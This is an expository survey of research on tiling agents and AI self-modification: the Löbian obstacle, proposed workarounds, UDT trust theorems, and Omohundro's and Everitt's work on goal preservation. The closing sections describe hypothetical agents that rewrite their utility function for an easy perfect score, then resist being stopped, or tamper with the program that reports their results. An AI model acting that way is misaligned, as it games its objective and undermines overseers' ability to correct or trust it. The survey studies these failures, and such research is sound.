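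Weaver (2013) gives a version without self-modification in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems, and the assistant uses the same proof system as the machine. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a statement that would license the machine to do something. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but from the report it can conclude only □A, that A is provable, and it can't get from there to A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

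The machine can't rely on its own reasoning in this way either. It might have a short proof that a proof of A exists, and a procedure for writing that proof out, but the proof might be too long for any computer to write. The machine would then have proved that A is provable but still couldn't act on A.

An obvious repair is to let □A license whatever A licenses. This works for both of Weaver's cases, but not for all others. The machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. Intuitively, the action is justified whichever half holds, but the repaired rule doesn't cover it.

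Weaver notes that handing over the power to act is harder still, because the first agent must affirm every judgement the second might ever make. The machine with the assistant could fetch the proof and check it, but a parent agent deciding whether to build a successor can't, because the successor hasn't found its proofs yet.

According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Gödel machine has the same problem. If it considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it can't prove that the new machine's proof system is consistent. They also describe a less obvious difficulty with the comparison in the target theorem. To prove that a candidate is strictly better than the present program, the machine needs an upper limit on how well the present program would do if it stayed in place. But if T were inconsistent, the present program could accept any rewrite, including, by luck,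 the best possible one. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that T is consistent. If their argument is right, even Schmidhuber's modest example of a subroutine that runs twice as fast would be very hard to approve.

### A chain that runs out

A proof system can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can prove it sound. So the parent could build a successor that uses a weaker system than its own.

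Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic plus the axioms about the registers. T₁ adds to T₀ an axiom for every property that a number can have: if T₀ proves that some number has the property, then the number does have it. We can number actions and treat safety as a property of those numbers, so the new axioms include the premise that the parent was missing. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. If T₀ is sound, all of these systems are.

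An agent that uses T₇ can now approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₆. It reads the successor's code and establishes that the successor does nothing without a T₆-proof of safety. An axiom of T₇ lets it conclude from the existence of such a proof that the action is safe. The successor can approve one that uses T₅ by the same reasoning. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor. Fallenstein and Soares make the same observation about a similar stack that they build on set theory.

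Each generation can also prove less mathematics than its parent. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, for example, and T₀ can't. The loss extends beyond such facts about logic to ordinary-looking arithmetic. We can write a whole number in powers of 2, with the exponents in powers of 2 too, then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then rewrite the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², the sequence goes to 3³ − 1 = 26, and then to 41, 60 and 83.

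These are called Goodstein sequences. They can grow for an extremely long time, but every one eventually reaches zero. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number, and can even prove that it has a proof for every starting number. But Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove that all the sequences reach zero. T₁ can prove it because its extra axioms let it infer from "T₀ proves this for every starting number" that "this is true for every starting number". So an agent that uses T₁ could prove that a program which runs through these sequences will always finish, but its successor could not.

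Starting with a stronger system doesn't remove the limit. Let T_ω be the system that contains the axioms of every Tₙ. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀, or T with any other finite number, but it has to pick one, and each later successor must use a lower number. Logicians can build systems stronger than T_ω and label them with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The chain of successors still has to end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

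A short program can generate the axioms for T with a subscript of a billion, so the designers could set the limit at a billion rewrites with little extra work, and the mathematics lost at any one step might never matter in practice. But if leaving the code unchanged counts as choosing a successor, every decision uses up a level, and an agent that made a million decisions a second would use up a billion levels in under seventeen minutes. The limit also applies regardless of whether a rewrite is good, so the last agent in the chain would have to turn down even a plainly safe improvement.

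### Deep Blue and the Vingean principle

The parent was stuck because it had to reason about every action the successor might take. It could have handled a single known action. Suppose it could work out in advance that the successor will write 2 and 6. It could then prove for itself that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and approve the successor. It would need no premise about T, because it would not have to rely on the successor's proof.

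But then the parent has solved the problem itself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with chess. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers wanted it to play better than they did, so they had to give up the ability to predict its moves. They could still predict how the game would end. As a chess program gets stronger, its programmers can be more confident that it will win but less confident about its next move.

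A reader of the Arbital page objects that a person could, in principle, run Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move right. This is true, but Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, and a person who examined one a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce a single second of its play. The objection shows that the principle is about resources, not what is possible in theory. A parent with unlimited time could predict any successor, but it would also have no use for a faster one.

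When Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it, Yudkowsky writes in *Vingean reflection*, they relied on a well-founded but abstract belief that its search was aimed at winning and was effective. They based this belief on their knowledge of how the program searched through possible continuations of the game. The parent needs the same kind of belief about its successor.

In the tiling formalism, this becomes a rule that the parent may refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action b". The parent may prove that every action the successor takes has some property, but its proof may not depend on knowing that the successor will write 2 and 6. All three displayed statements about the successor and its proofs have this form.

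The rule also explains why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked with agents that act on proof, although this is an unrealistic way to make decisions. The usual model of a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate this for "build the successor", the agent would have to work out what the successor would do in each situation. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares say that this framework fails to reflect the Vingean principle. They chose proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning, which lets an agent establish something about all of a successor's actions without listing them.

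### Three requirements together

The obstacle depends on imposing several requirements at once. The Vingean principle requires the parent to approve the successor without foreseeing its actions. Without this requirement, the parent could check each action itself, but it could never build anything smarter than itself. The tiling principle requires agents of a given design to be able to approve successors of the same design, without limit. Without this second requirement, a parent using T₇ could approve a successor using T₆, but the chain of successors would eventually end.

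Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also impose a naturalistic principle, under which the agent treats itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world and decides whether to build a successor by considering the consequences. Without this principle, an agent could follow a built-in rule to approve any copy of itself without considering what the copy would do.

Each of the three is reasonable on its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for changes to the logic that would let an agent satisfy all three, and they found some, but each has a drawback.

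## Ways around the obstacle and what each one costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes two ways to stop a chain of successors from running out. Later researchers tried weakening what the agent has to prove, or replacing proof with probability. The most recent work is instead about whether the agent has any reason to interfere with its later self.

### Counting down from a number nobody can find

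One way to keep the chain going is to start the countdown from a number that no agent can find. Suppose a computer searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the search never succeeds, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this. The designer gives the agent the false axiom that the search succeeds at some step K. The agent can run the search for a while and prove that K is more than a billion, but it will never find K.

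Think of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on as the levels of a tower. Let S₀ be a system that contains T₀, the axiom that K exists, and axioms to the effect that whatever level K proves is true. S₁ is the same except that it trusts level K − 1, S₂ trusts level K − 2, and so on. Inside S₀, an agent can reason about S₁ like this:

1. Level K proves all the axioms of S₁. It can run the search to step K and confirm that it succeeds there, and it has axioms that level K − 1 is sound, because each level has such axioms about the one below.
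2. So whatever S₁ proves, level K proves too.
3. Whatever level K proves is true, by the axioms of S₀.
4. So whatever S₁ proves is true.

That is the premise the parent was missing, so an agent that uses S₀ can approve a successor that uses S₁. By the same reasoning, an agent that uses S₁ can approve one that uses S₂, and so on. K is larger than any number the agents could count to, so the countdown never reaches zero. Every system in the sequence contains T₀, so every successor can prove at least what T₀ proves.

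The drawback is that every agent in the line falsely believes the line will end after K generations. This does limited harm, because proofs that something never happens are still reliable. Suppose S₀ proved that a program never writes a wrong pair of numbers to the registers, and the program wrote one at its thousandth step. S₀ could also prove that the program does write a wrong pair, by following it for a thousand steps. S₀ would then be inconsistent, but it is consistent as long as ZFC is.

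Proofs that something eventually happens are unreliable, since S₀ "proves" that the search eventually succeeds. Suppose the agent's job is to make sure somebody presses a button. It can prove that its successor will act, and that the successor acts only if it has proved that somebody will press the button. So the agent builds the successor and leaves the button alone. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

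### Safe for κ steps

Benja Fallenstein found a scheme that needs no false axiom. It appears in the 2013 paper as parametric polymorphism, a programming term for code that works the same way on any type of data. The scheme adds a symbol, κ, to the proof system to stand for an unspecified whole number. The agent may take an action once it has proved that the action keeps things safe for the next κ steps.

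The system, T_κ, has a new axiom for every property φ that a number can have:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

Suppose the parent wants to build a successor that uses the same T_κ and the same rule. The successor will act only after proving in T_κ that the action is safe for κ steps. The new axiom lets the parent conclude that any such action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one more step, which the parent can check is safe, making κ safe steps in total. The parent's own rule requires κ safe steps, so the parent can approve the successor, and the design tiles.

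Löb's theorem doesn't get in the way, because the axiom leads from a proof of φ(κ) only to the slightly weaker φ(κ − 1), not to φ(κ) itself. The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They are trivially true when κ is 0. If everything T_κ proves is true when κ is 0, then the axioms are true when κ is 1, and the same reasoning applies to each larger number. The designers can therefore see from outside the system that the agent's actions are safe for any number of steps, although the agent can prove this only for κ steps.

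The agent loses the ability to promise results. T_κ has to be true even when κ is 0, so it can't prove that κ is at least 5. An agent with a five-step job therefore can't prove that it will finish within κ steps, however simple the job is. The scheme works for goals like the register agent's rule about doing no harm, but goals that require getting something done need a different treatment.

Weaver finds that both schemes "have a nonstandard flavor" and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless somebody changes the problem in a fundamental way.

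### Successors in an uncertain world

The register agent's environment was very simple, since writing a number to a register always worked. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) considers agents whose actions have uncertain effects. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent sits at one node, and one of its actions may write a program into another node. That program then becomes the agent's successor.

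This agent has two parts. An untrusted suggester looks for actions and proofs, and a trusted verifier carries out an action only if the proof is valid. The agent also has a fallback policy, something safe to do if the suggester finds nothing. The proof must show that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback. To approve a successor, the parent has to prove four things:

- The successor either follows its own fallback policy or has a proof that its action is at least as good.
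- The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the parent's.
- The successor's proof system is sound.
- The other node will in fact run the program that the parent writes into it.

Soares then relaxes the last condition, since a cosmic ray or a rival agent might interfere. The parent now has to prove only that the attempt is worthwhile given the chance of failure. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 100, the successor's is worth 110, and installation has a 1% chance of failing. If failure is worth 0, the attempt is worth at least 0.99 × 110 = 108.9, and the parent can go ahead. If failure is worth −1,000, the figure drops to 98.9, and this argument no longer justifies the attempt.

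These conditions can be met in a concrete case. Soares shows how to express Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots build and reprogram other robots, as a causal graph of the right kind. But meeting the soundness condition still requires getting around the Löbian obstacle. A parent can do this by building a successor that uses a weaker proof system, in which case the chain of successors eventually ends, or by using one of the schemes from 2013. Soares does show that the world outside the agent need not add much to the difficulty.

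### Assertible instead of true

Weaver starts from the case where the agent has proved "A or □A" and still can't act. Weaver's repair lets agents reason about whether a statement is assertible, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. This is looser than having a proof in a particular formal system.

The agent may infer from A that A is assertible, but it may not assume in general that whatever is assertible is true. That would mean accepting every justification at once, including any that relied on the assumption itself. The agent also may not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. If either assumption were allowed, the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" would produce a contradiction.

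Weaver adds an axiom that the system's main axioms are all assertible. The system can then show line by line that every step of any proof is assertible, which lets it prove the general statement that all its theorems are assertible. Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't rule this out, because the system proves only that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true. Weaver also proves that if the original arithmetic is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible.

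Agents can use this once their designers adopt one more rule, that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". Then "A or □A" is enough to permit the action, because A is assertible if it either holds or is provable. An assistant's report that it has proved A is also enough, so the agent doesn't need to fetch the proof.

Weaver's easier answer is to let the second agent think and report but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Letting successors act is harder. For that case, Weaver introduces unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one more than the next. The first agent may act once it has proved that doing so makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The second needs κ₂ layers. When the first agent reasons about the second one's proofs, it adds one layer,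 and because κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, this gives it the number of layers it needs to act.

All the agents in this line use the same proof system, but each has its own standard for acting. No ordinary sequence of whole numbers goes down forever, so this approach also counts down from a number nobody can name. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large unspecified number and calls this "a fairly reasonable intuition" for an admittedly nonstandard system.

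### Giving up knowledge of one's own knowledge

Ahrenbach's two logics of 2024 keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. They drop another assumption used in Löb's proof, that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. Agents in both logics have consistent beliefs. In one logic, an agent believes a statement only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows the statement. The other requires only that the agent's knowledge not rule out this possibility. Löb's theorem doesn't follow in either logic.

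Ahrenbach argues that this suits people better, since a cautious person doesn't assume that every belief counts as knowledge. That is plausible, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on proof. Ahrenbach can drop the principle because it is an optional axiom in a logic of knowledge. In a proof system that contains ordinary arithmetic, it is a theorem about checking proofs, and removing it would mean removing the arithmetic too.

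### Probabilities in place of proofs

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that an agent that never claims certainty might escape the obstacle, although Armstrong did not prove that any such agent tiles.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out that year how far a system of probabilities could know itself. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to all the statements in its language, including statements about its own probabilities, and satisfy this principle:

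if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Here a and b are any two fractions. The system can determine its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. The margin is needed because of sentences like G, which states "P(G) is less than ½". If P(G) were below ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that statement, which is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½, and the system can't settle whether it is below ½. If the system could determine its own probabilities exactly, G would lead to a contradiction.

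No computer could run this system. It also describes what an agent believes about its own beliefs, which isn't enough to give the agent a reason to let a successor act on them.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues came closer in 2016 with logical induction, a method that a computer can run, though very slowly. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and uses the share's price as the statement's probability. Demski and colleagues describe the idea as a change to an old test of rationality, in which beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that is certain to lose the believer money. That test is unfair to a reasoner with limited computing power, since a bookmaker who has done more arithmetic can always win. Logical induction requires only that no strategy which is quick to compute can make unlimited profits from the prices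 while risking a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Suppose we ask it today how likely a statement is, given that in a year it will assign the statement a probability above 80%. It will answer about 80% or higher, with an error that shrinks towards zero as it keeps running. It can therefore infer "it is probably true" from "I will be confident", which is very close to the inference the proving agent could not make, from "my successor will have a proof" to "it is true".

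This did not immediately give a tiling theorem. The result holds only in the long run, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the result offers no assurance about a rewrite made soon. It also covers only beliefs, not the choices that tiling is about. To decide whether to alter a later choice, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took actions that it will not take, and it never sees how those turn out. Designers usually deal with this by having the agent explore, which means occasionally acting at random. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* shows why that causes trouble here. Its argument relies on the later agent always choosing the best action, so it fails if that agent sometimes explores. But without exploration, the estimates that the argument needs may not be well defined.

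### Trust as having no wish to interfere

*Understanding Trust* (2025) gives up proving that each successor action is safe. Demski and colleagues consider an agent that makes one decision at each of two moments. The earlier agent trusts the later one if it can modify the later agent but does not prefer to. A property tiles if the earlier agent trusts the later one whenever some of the possible modifications would destroy the property. Trust is always relative to a particular list of possible modifications.

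They apply this to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. The standard example involves Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, Omega gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. An ordinary decision-maker who sees heads refuses, since paying is now a pure loss. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing.

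The ordinary agent therefore has a reason to modify itself before the flip so that it will pay. The UDT agent pays anyway, so it doesn't need to change. This is why Demski and colleagues thought UDT was a good candidate for tiling, though they knew of no published tiling theorem for it.

Dai proposed two versions. In both, u is utility and E is an average based on the agent's original beliefs:

- **UDT 1.0** takes one situation at a time. In situation o, it picks the action a with the highest E[u, given that I do a in situation o].
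- **UDT 1.1** picks a whole policy at once, an action for every situation, with the highest E[u, given that this is my policy].

Version 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It knows which try it is on, and that two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If it believes it has an 80% chance of pressing red on the other try, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. Version 1.1 compares complete policies and presses green both times.

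### The theorem for UDT 1.1

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, that the value of a policy depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Demski and colleagues call this Policy Fairness. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it always turns left at a certain corner. It could also go through the same motions without changing anything, then turn left by choice. An observer would see the same behaviour, so by Policy Fairness the two policies have the same value. Any policy that involves self-modification has an equally valuable alternative without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

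Some assumption of this kind seems necessary for any tiling theorem, because otherwise the environment could give worse outcomes to agents that leave themselves alone. But it excludes cases like the van, whose designers wanted a new planner because the old one was too slow. In this theory, an agent gains nothing from computing the same choices faster or from keeping its code readable. A rewrite that turned the program into forty thousand unreadable lines with the same behaviour would be just as good by the agent's standard. The theorem rules out a strict preference for modification, so it doesn't stop an agent from making a change to which it is indifferent.

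Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with UDT 1.1 because it also violates the Vingean principle. It settles every choice in one enormous calculation, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one.

### The theorems for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 does leave later choices to later thinking. Their first theorem for it adds an assumption called Policy Coordination, which excludes problems like the one with the buttons. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of its actions, judged separately, must also look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. Given Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They consider Policy Coordination little better than assuming the conclusion, and call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" by the agent that its own decisions are good.

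Their main theorem makes the agent reason about how it decides. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action fixes exactly one choice, in some other situation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Forcing a choice is worth the same as going through the motions and then making that choice freely.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best second action considered alone is also the second half of the best pair of actions.
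- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action this will lead to.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent expects a choice it knows only as "whichever is best" to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could name.

Suppose that this evening the van's program can force tomorrow's program to take the hill road. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that forcing it is worth the same as doing something harmless this evening and choosing the hill road tomorrow. That can't be worth more than the best available pair of actions for the two days. Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value) implies that the agent can do at least as well this evening if it knows only that tomorrow's choice will be the second action in the best pair. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure then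 imply that tomorrow's program will choose that action anyway. So the agent gains nothing by forcing the choice.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Say the program calculates that the best pair, which includes the hill road, is worth 100. It then evaluates leaving tomorrow's choice open. It can predict that tomorrow's program will pick whatever comes out best, but it can't complete that calculation tonight and is uncertain of the result, so it values the open choice at 95. Forcing the hill road therefore scores 5 higher, and the agent modifies itself. The assumption rules out this situation, though an agent with limited computing power could easily be in it.

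The agent doesn't have to foresee its later action, but its estimate of that action's value has to be at least as high as if it did. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Another weakness is that the agent must form expectations about its own expectations. The probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues could supply these without contradiction, but it can't run on a computer.

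They also think the restriction to fixing one choice could be loosened a good deal, but not removed for agents that learn from experience. An agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences, so it can't learn whether such changes are good.

### An attempt to relax the main assumption

A commenter on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* notes that tiling arguments always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is when something tiles. By June 2026, one attempt to weaken those assumptions had appeared. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. It shows that this error does not grow through the rest of the proof, so modifying itself never looks more than ε better to the agent than staying as it is. In the van example, ε is 5, so forcing the hill road looks better by at most 5.

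The error also has to shrink. For this, the manuscript uses a type of learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. The agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and tests its estimates against the rewards it receives. Under the manuscript's conditions, the average error over all rounds so far tends to zero. The same holds for the errors that arise when the other assumptions are only approximately true.

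What the agent expects to do in one situation still must not depend on what it does in another. The manuscript gives an example of what goes wrong if it does. Action A yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on a second choice, and action B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whatever the second choice is. But if the agent expects to follow A with the bad second choice and B with the good one, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and picks B.

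The manuscript offers two ways to do without this condition. The agent can check that its usual action is the best one whatever the second choice is. It then won't want to modify itself, but it may be stuck with a policy that isn't the best overall. Or it can commit itself to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. This exploration has no effect on the long-run average, which gets around the difficulty in the earlier probabilistic argument. The agent doesn't have to try self-modification, since it can test the equivalent pair of ordinary actions. But exploring doesn't help an agent that decides only once, and it requires rewards stable enough to learn from.

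A guarantee about averages is weak protection against permanent changes. Suppose the error is 5 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero in all others. After a thousand rounds the average is 0.02, and it keeps falling towards zero, but rounds in which the agent would like to modify itself keep occurring. This may not matter much if a modification determines only one choice, but if it replaces the whole program, one such round is enough for the agent to lose its original program permanently.

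The theorem also covers only modifications that don't change how the agent forms beliefs. The manuscript lists as an open question what happens if the successor has its own separate system of probabilities. A smarter successor built by the agent would normally have one.

### Joining UDT to limited computing power

Demski and colleagues hope to get a more realistic theorem by combining UDT with logical induction, but the two don't fit together well. UDT follows the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs are close to arbitrary because they precede any computation. The agent would need to treat the results of later computation somewhat like evidence.

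Another version of Omega's game illustrates the goal. The coin is biased by an unknown amount, and Omega first shows you some practice flips. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular flips, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both cases, because it uses the flips exactly when Omega's prediction depends on them. Nobody has yet achieved this for what an agent learns by calculating, partly because it isn't clear what should count as an observation in that case.

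Size is also a problem, because a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement listing all those probabilities is much longer than any statement it covers. So the inductor has no probability for a description of its own complete state of belief, and UDT needs one. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification to deal with this. Martín Soto and Demski also specified a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues don't consider it a very good one, and it led to no tiling theorem.

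Even a successful combination would need a source for the agent's original beliefs. In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers this a real drawback of UDT, since the decision problem doesn't supply those beliefs. For example, it is unclear which mathematical truths the agent should count as known from the start.

| Proposal | What it achieves | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descending proof systems (2013) | An endless line of successors, none weaker than T₀ | Each agent falsely believes the line will end, and may put off a job forever |
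| Parametric polymorphism (2013) | Successors with the same proof system and the same rule | The agent can prove safety for κ steps, but not that it will finish a job |
| Probabilistic reflection (2013) | A system that knows its own probabilities to within any margin | No computer can run it |
| Weaver's assertibility | A system that affirms all its own theorems as assertible | Assertible doesn't imply true, and successors that act need another endless countdown |
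| Soares's causal graphs | Approval of successors in a world with chance and failed installations | The parent must still prove the successor's proof system sound |
| Logical induction (2016) | Trust in one's own later beliefs | It holds only in the long run and doesn't cover choices |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Knowledge that is always true, without contradiction | Agents may not know what they know, and proof systems can't use the remedy |
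| UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues | No strict preference for self-modification | The agent must settle every choice in advance |
| UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues | The same, without foreseeing later choices | The agent must not undervalue a choice it hasn't yet worked out |
| *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* | The same, with an error that averages out to zero | Occasional errors never stop, and the successor must keep the same system of beliefs |

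### Where the programme went

In 2024 MIRI turned its main effort to policy and public communication. Work on tiling has continued on a small scale elsewhere, mostly by Demski and his collaborators. His paper with Hsia and Rapoport was in draft in 2024. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Hsia and Rapoport joined as co-authors through a project he ran in spring 2025 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Hanna Gábor and Roman Malov also took part, and the group continued to meet weekly. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him at an organisation called AFFINE and describes him as looking for fellows who can read and write mathematical proofs.

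The aims have broadened since 2013. Demski and colleagues want theorems that also describe when people can justifiably trust an AI, and when an AI would be content to let people correct it or shut it down. They admit that tiling theorems are a long way from giving much practical advice on these questions. In *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that he has many ideas for improving on the 2025 results and has struggled to narrow them down to an achievable next theorem.

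Two other papers discuss the obstacle without trying to remove it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as one of two formal barriers to recursive self-improvement, along with Rice's theorem. It proposes giving up exact self-verification and settling for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites tiling as related work in studying whether a procedure can check a proposed modification against the agent it would replace.

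## The view that a rational agent will protect its own goals

The theorems of 2025 describe agents that don't want to interfere with their later selves. A simpler argument for much the same conclusion dates from 2008 and doesn't depend on a proof system or updateless choice. An agent that considers changing its goal has to judge the change by its present goal, because it has no other standard. A successor that pursues something else will usually do badly by that standard, so the agent has a reason not to build it. If this is right, an agent will keep its goal through a rewrite without its designers having to force it to.

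### Omohundro's argument

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) applied this argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system. The system could be built from logical rules or neural networks, as long as it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

Omohundro starts from the lasting effects of a rewrite. A faster way to compare routes would help the van's program every day afterwards, but a subtle change to its goal could make every later day worse by the standard of its current goal. An agent that loves books could acquire the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious agent, and would then work against what it had wanted. He concludes that such systems will deliberate carefully before they modify themselves, and will first try to understand their own workings in detail.

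He also expects them to make their goals explicit. Even if the builders buried the goal in a complicated algorithm, an agent that can foresee its future versions making further changes has a reason to write the goal down clearly, so that those changes serve it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) repeats this prediction. An explicit goal would make a trained system a little more like a designed agent, although the agent would be writing for its own use and might not choose a notation that people can read.

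Omohundro thought barriers could not stop an agent from modifying itself. An agent that can't edit its own code could build a second program to do the new calculation, or write an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) and edit the code that runs on it. So he relies on what the agent wants to do rather than on barriers.

He allows three exceptions, which all arise because the utility function is stored in the world. Somebody could write a utility function that rewards the agent for having a stored utility function of zero, though this is unlikely. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent that faces threats might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and show the change to its opponents to deter them. The last exception is the most troubling, because the agent has good reasons for the change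 and ends up with a different goal.

The wording of the goal matters too. If a chess robot counts its wins in a register and its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess. Omohundro thought a goal of winning actual games would avoid this problem.

### Judging the future by the present goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, the agent makes two choices at every step. It picks an action in the world, and it picks the program or the utility function that it will have at the next step. A utility function u scores each step between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

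total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The agent estimates this total for each option using a rule called its value function. The rule must specify whether to score the future with the agent's present utility function or with whichever one it has by then. It must also specify whether the agent should expect the actions of its present program or those of its successor. Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent whose value functions differ on these points.

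Suppose the van's utility function scores a day's deliveries higher the faster they are finished, and scores a day in the depot 0. The best routes score 0.8 a day. One morning the program finds that, while sending the van out, it can also install a new utility function that scores every possible day 1. Its successor would have no reason to prefer one route to another, so assume it leaves the van in the depot for good.

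A hedonistic agent scores each day by the utility function it will have after that day's choice. If it keeps the old function, it expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it installs the new one, it expects 1 × 10 = 10, so it makes the change. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present program will keep choosing the routes whatever it installs. It expects 8 either way and might make the change by accident. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts what its successor will do. If it installs the new function, it expects 0.8 for today's round and nothing afterwards, so it keeps the old one.

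| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects actions from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the easy goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present program | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present program | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its successor | 8 | 0.8 |

Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem about the hedonistic agent still holds if the agent predicts its successor's actions correctly. It could know that the van will never leave the depot again and still value the change at 10. Once it has made the change, it may care only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. They warn that designs which maximise the score at each step, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward), can create an incentive to make such a change.

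For the realistic agent, they prove that if its first program is optimal, every program it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose a candidate replacement would act worse than the original program after one particular observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so this flaw lowers the candidate's expected total utility below that of the original program. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install the candidate. The same reasoning applies to each later program. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its current utility function.

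They admit that saying a realistic agent does well is nearly a tautology, since its value function is defined as the expected total on the original scale. It is still useful to know which value functions fail, because a designer could easily write one of them by mistake. People could read a designed agent's value function before switching the agent on and see which type it is, which is much easier than checking every successor the agent might build.

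The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must maximise expected utility perfectly and know which of its actions will modify it. Neither its scores nor its observations may depend directly on whether it has modified itself, an assumption similar to the Policy Fairness of the 2025 theorems. This rules out Omohundro's case of deterrence, which works only because opponents notice the modification and respond to it. Even under these assumptions, an agent may tamper with the information it receives. A realistic chess agent won't change its goal to something easier, but it might alter the program that reports who has won.

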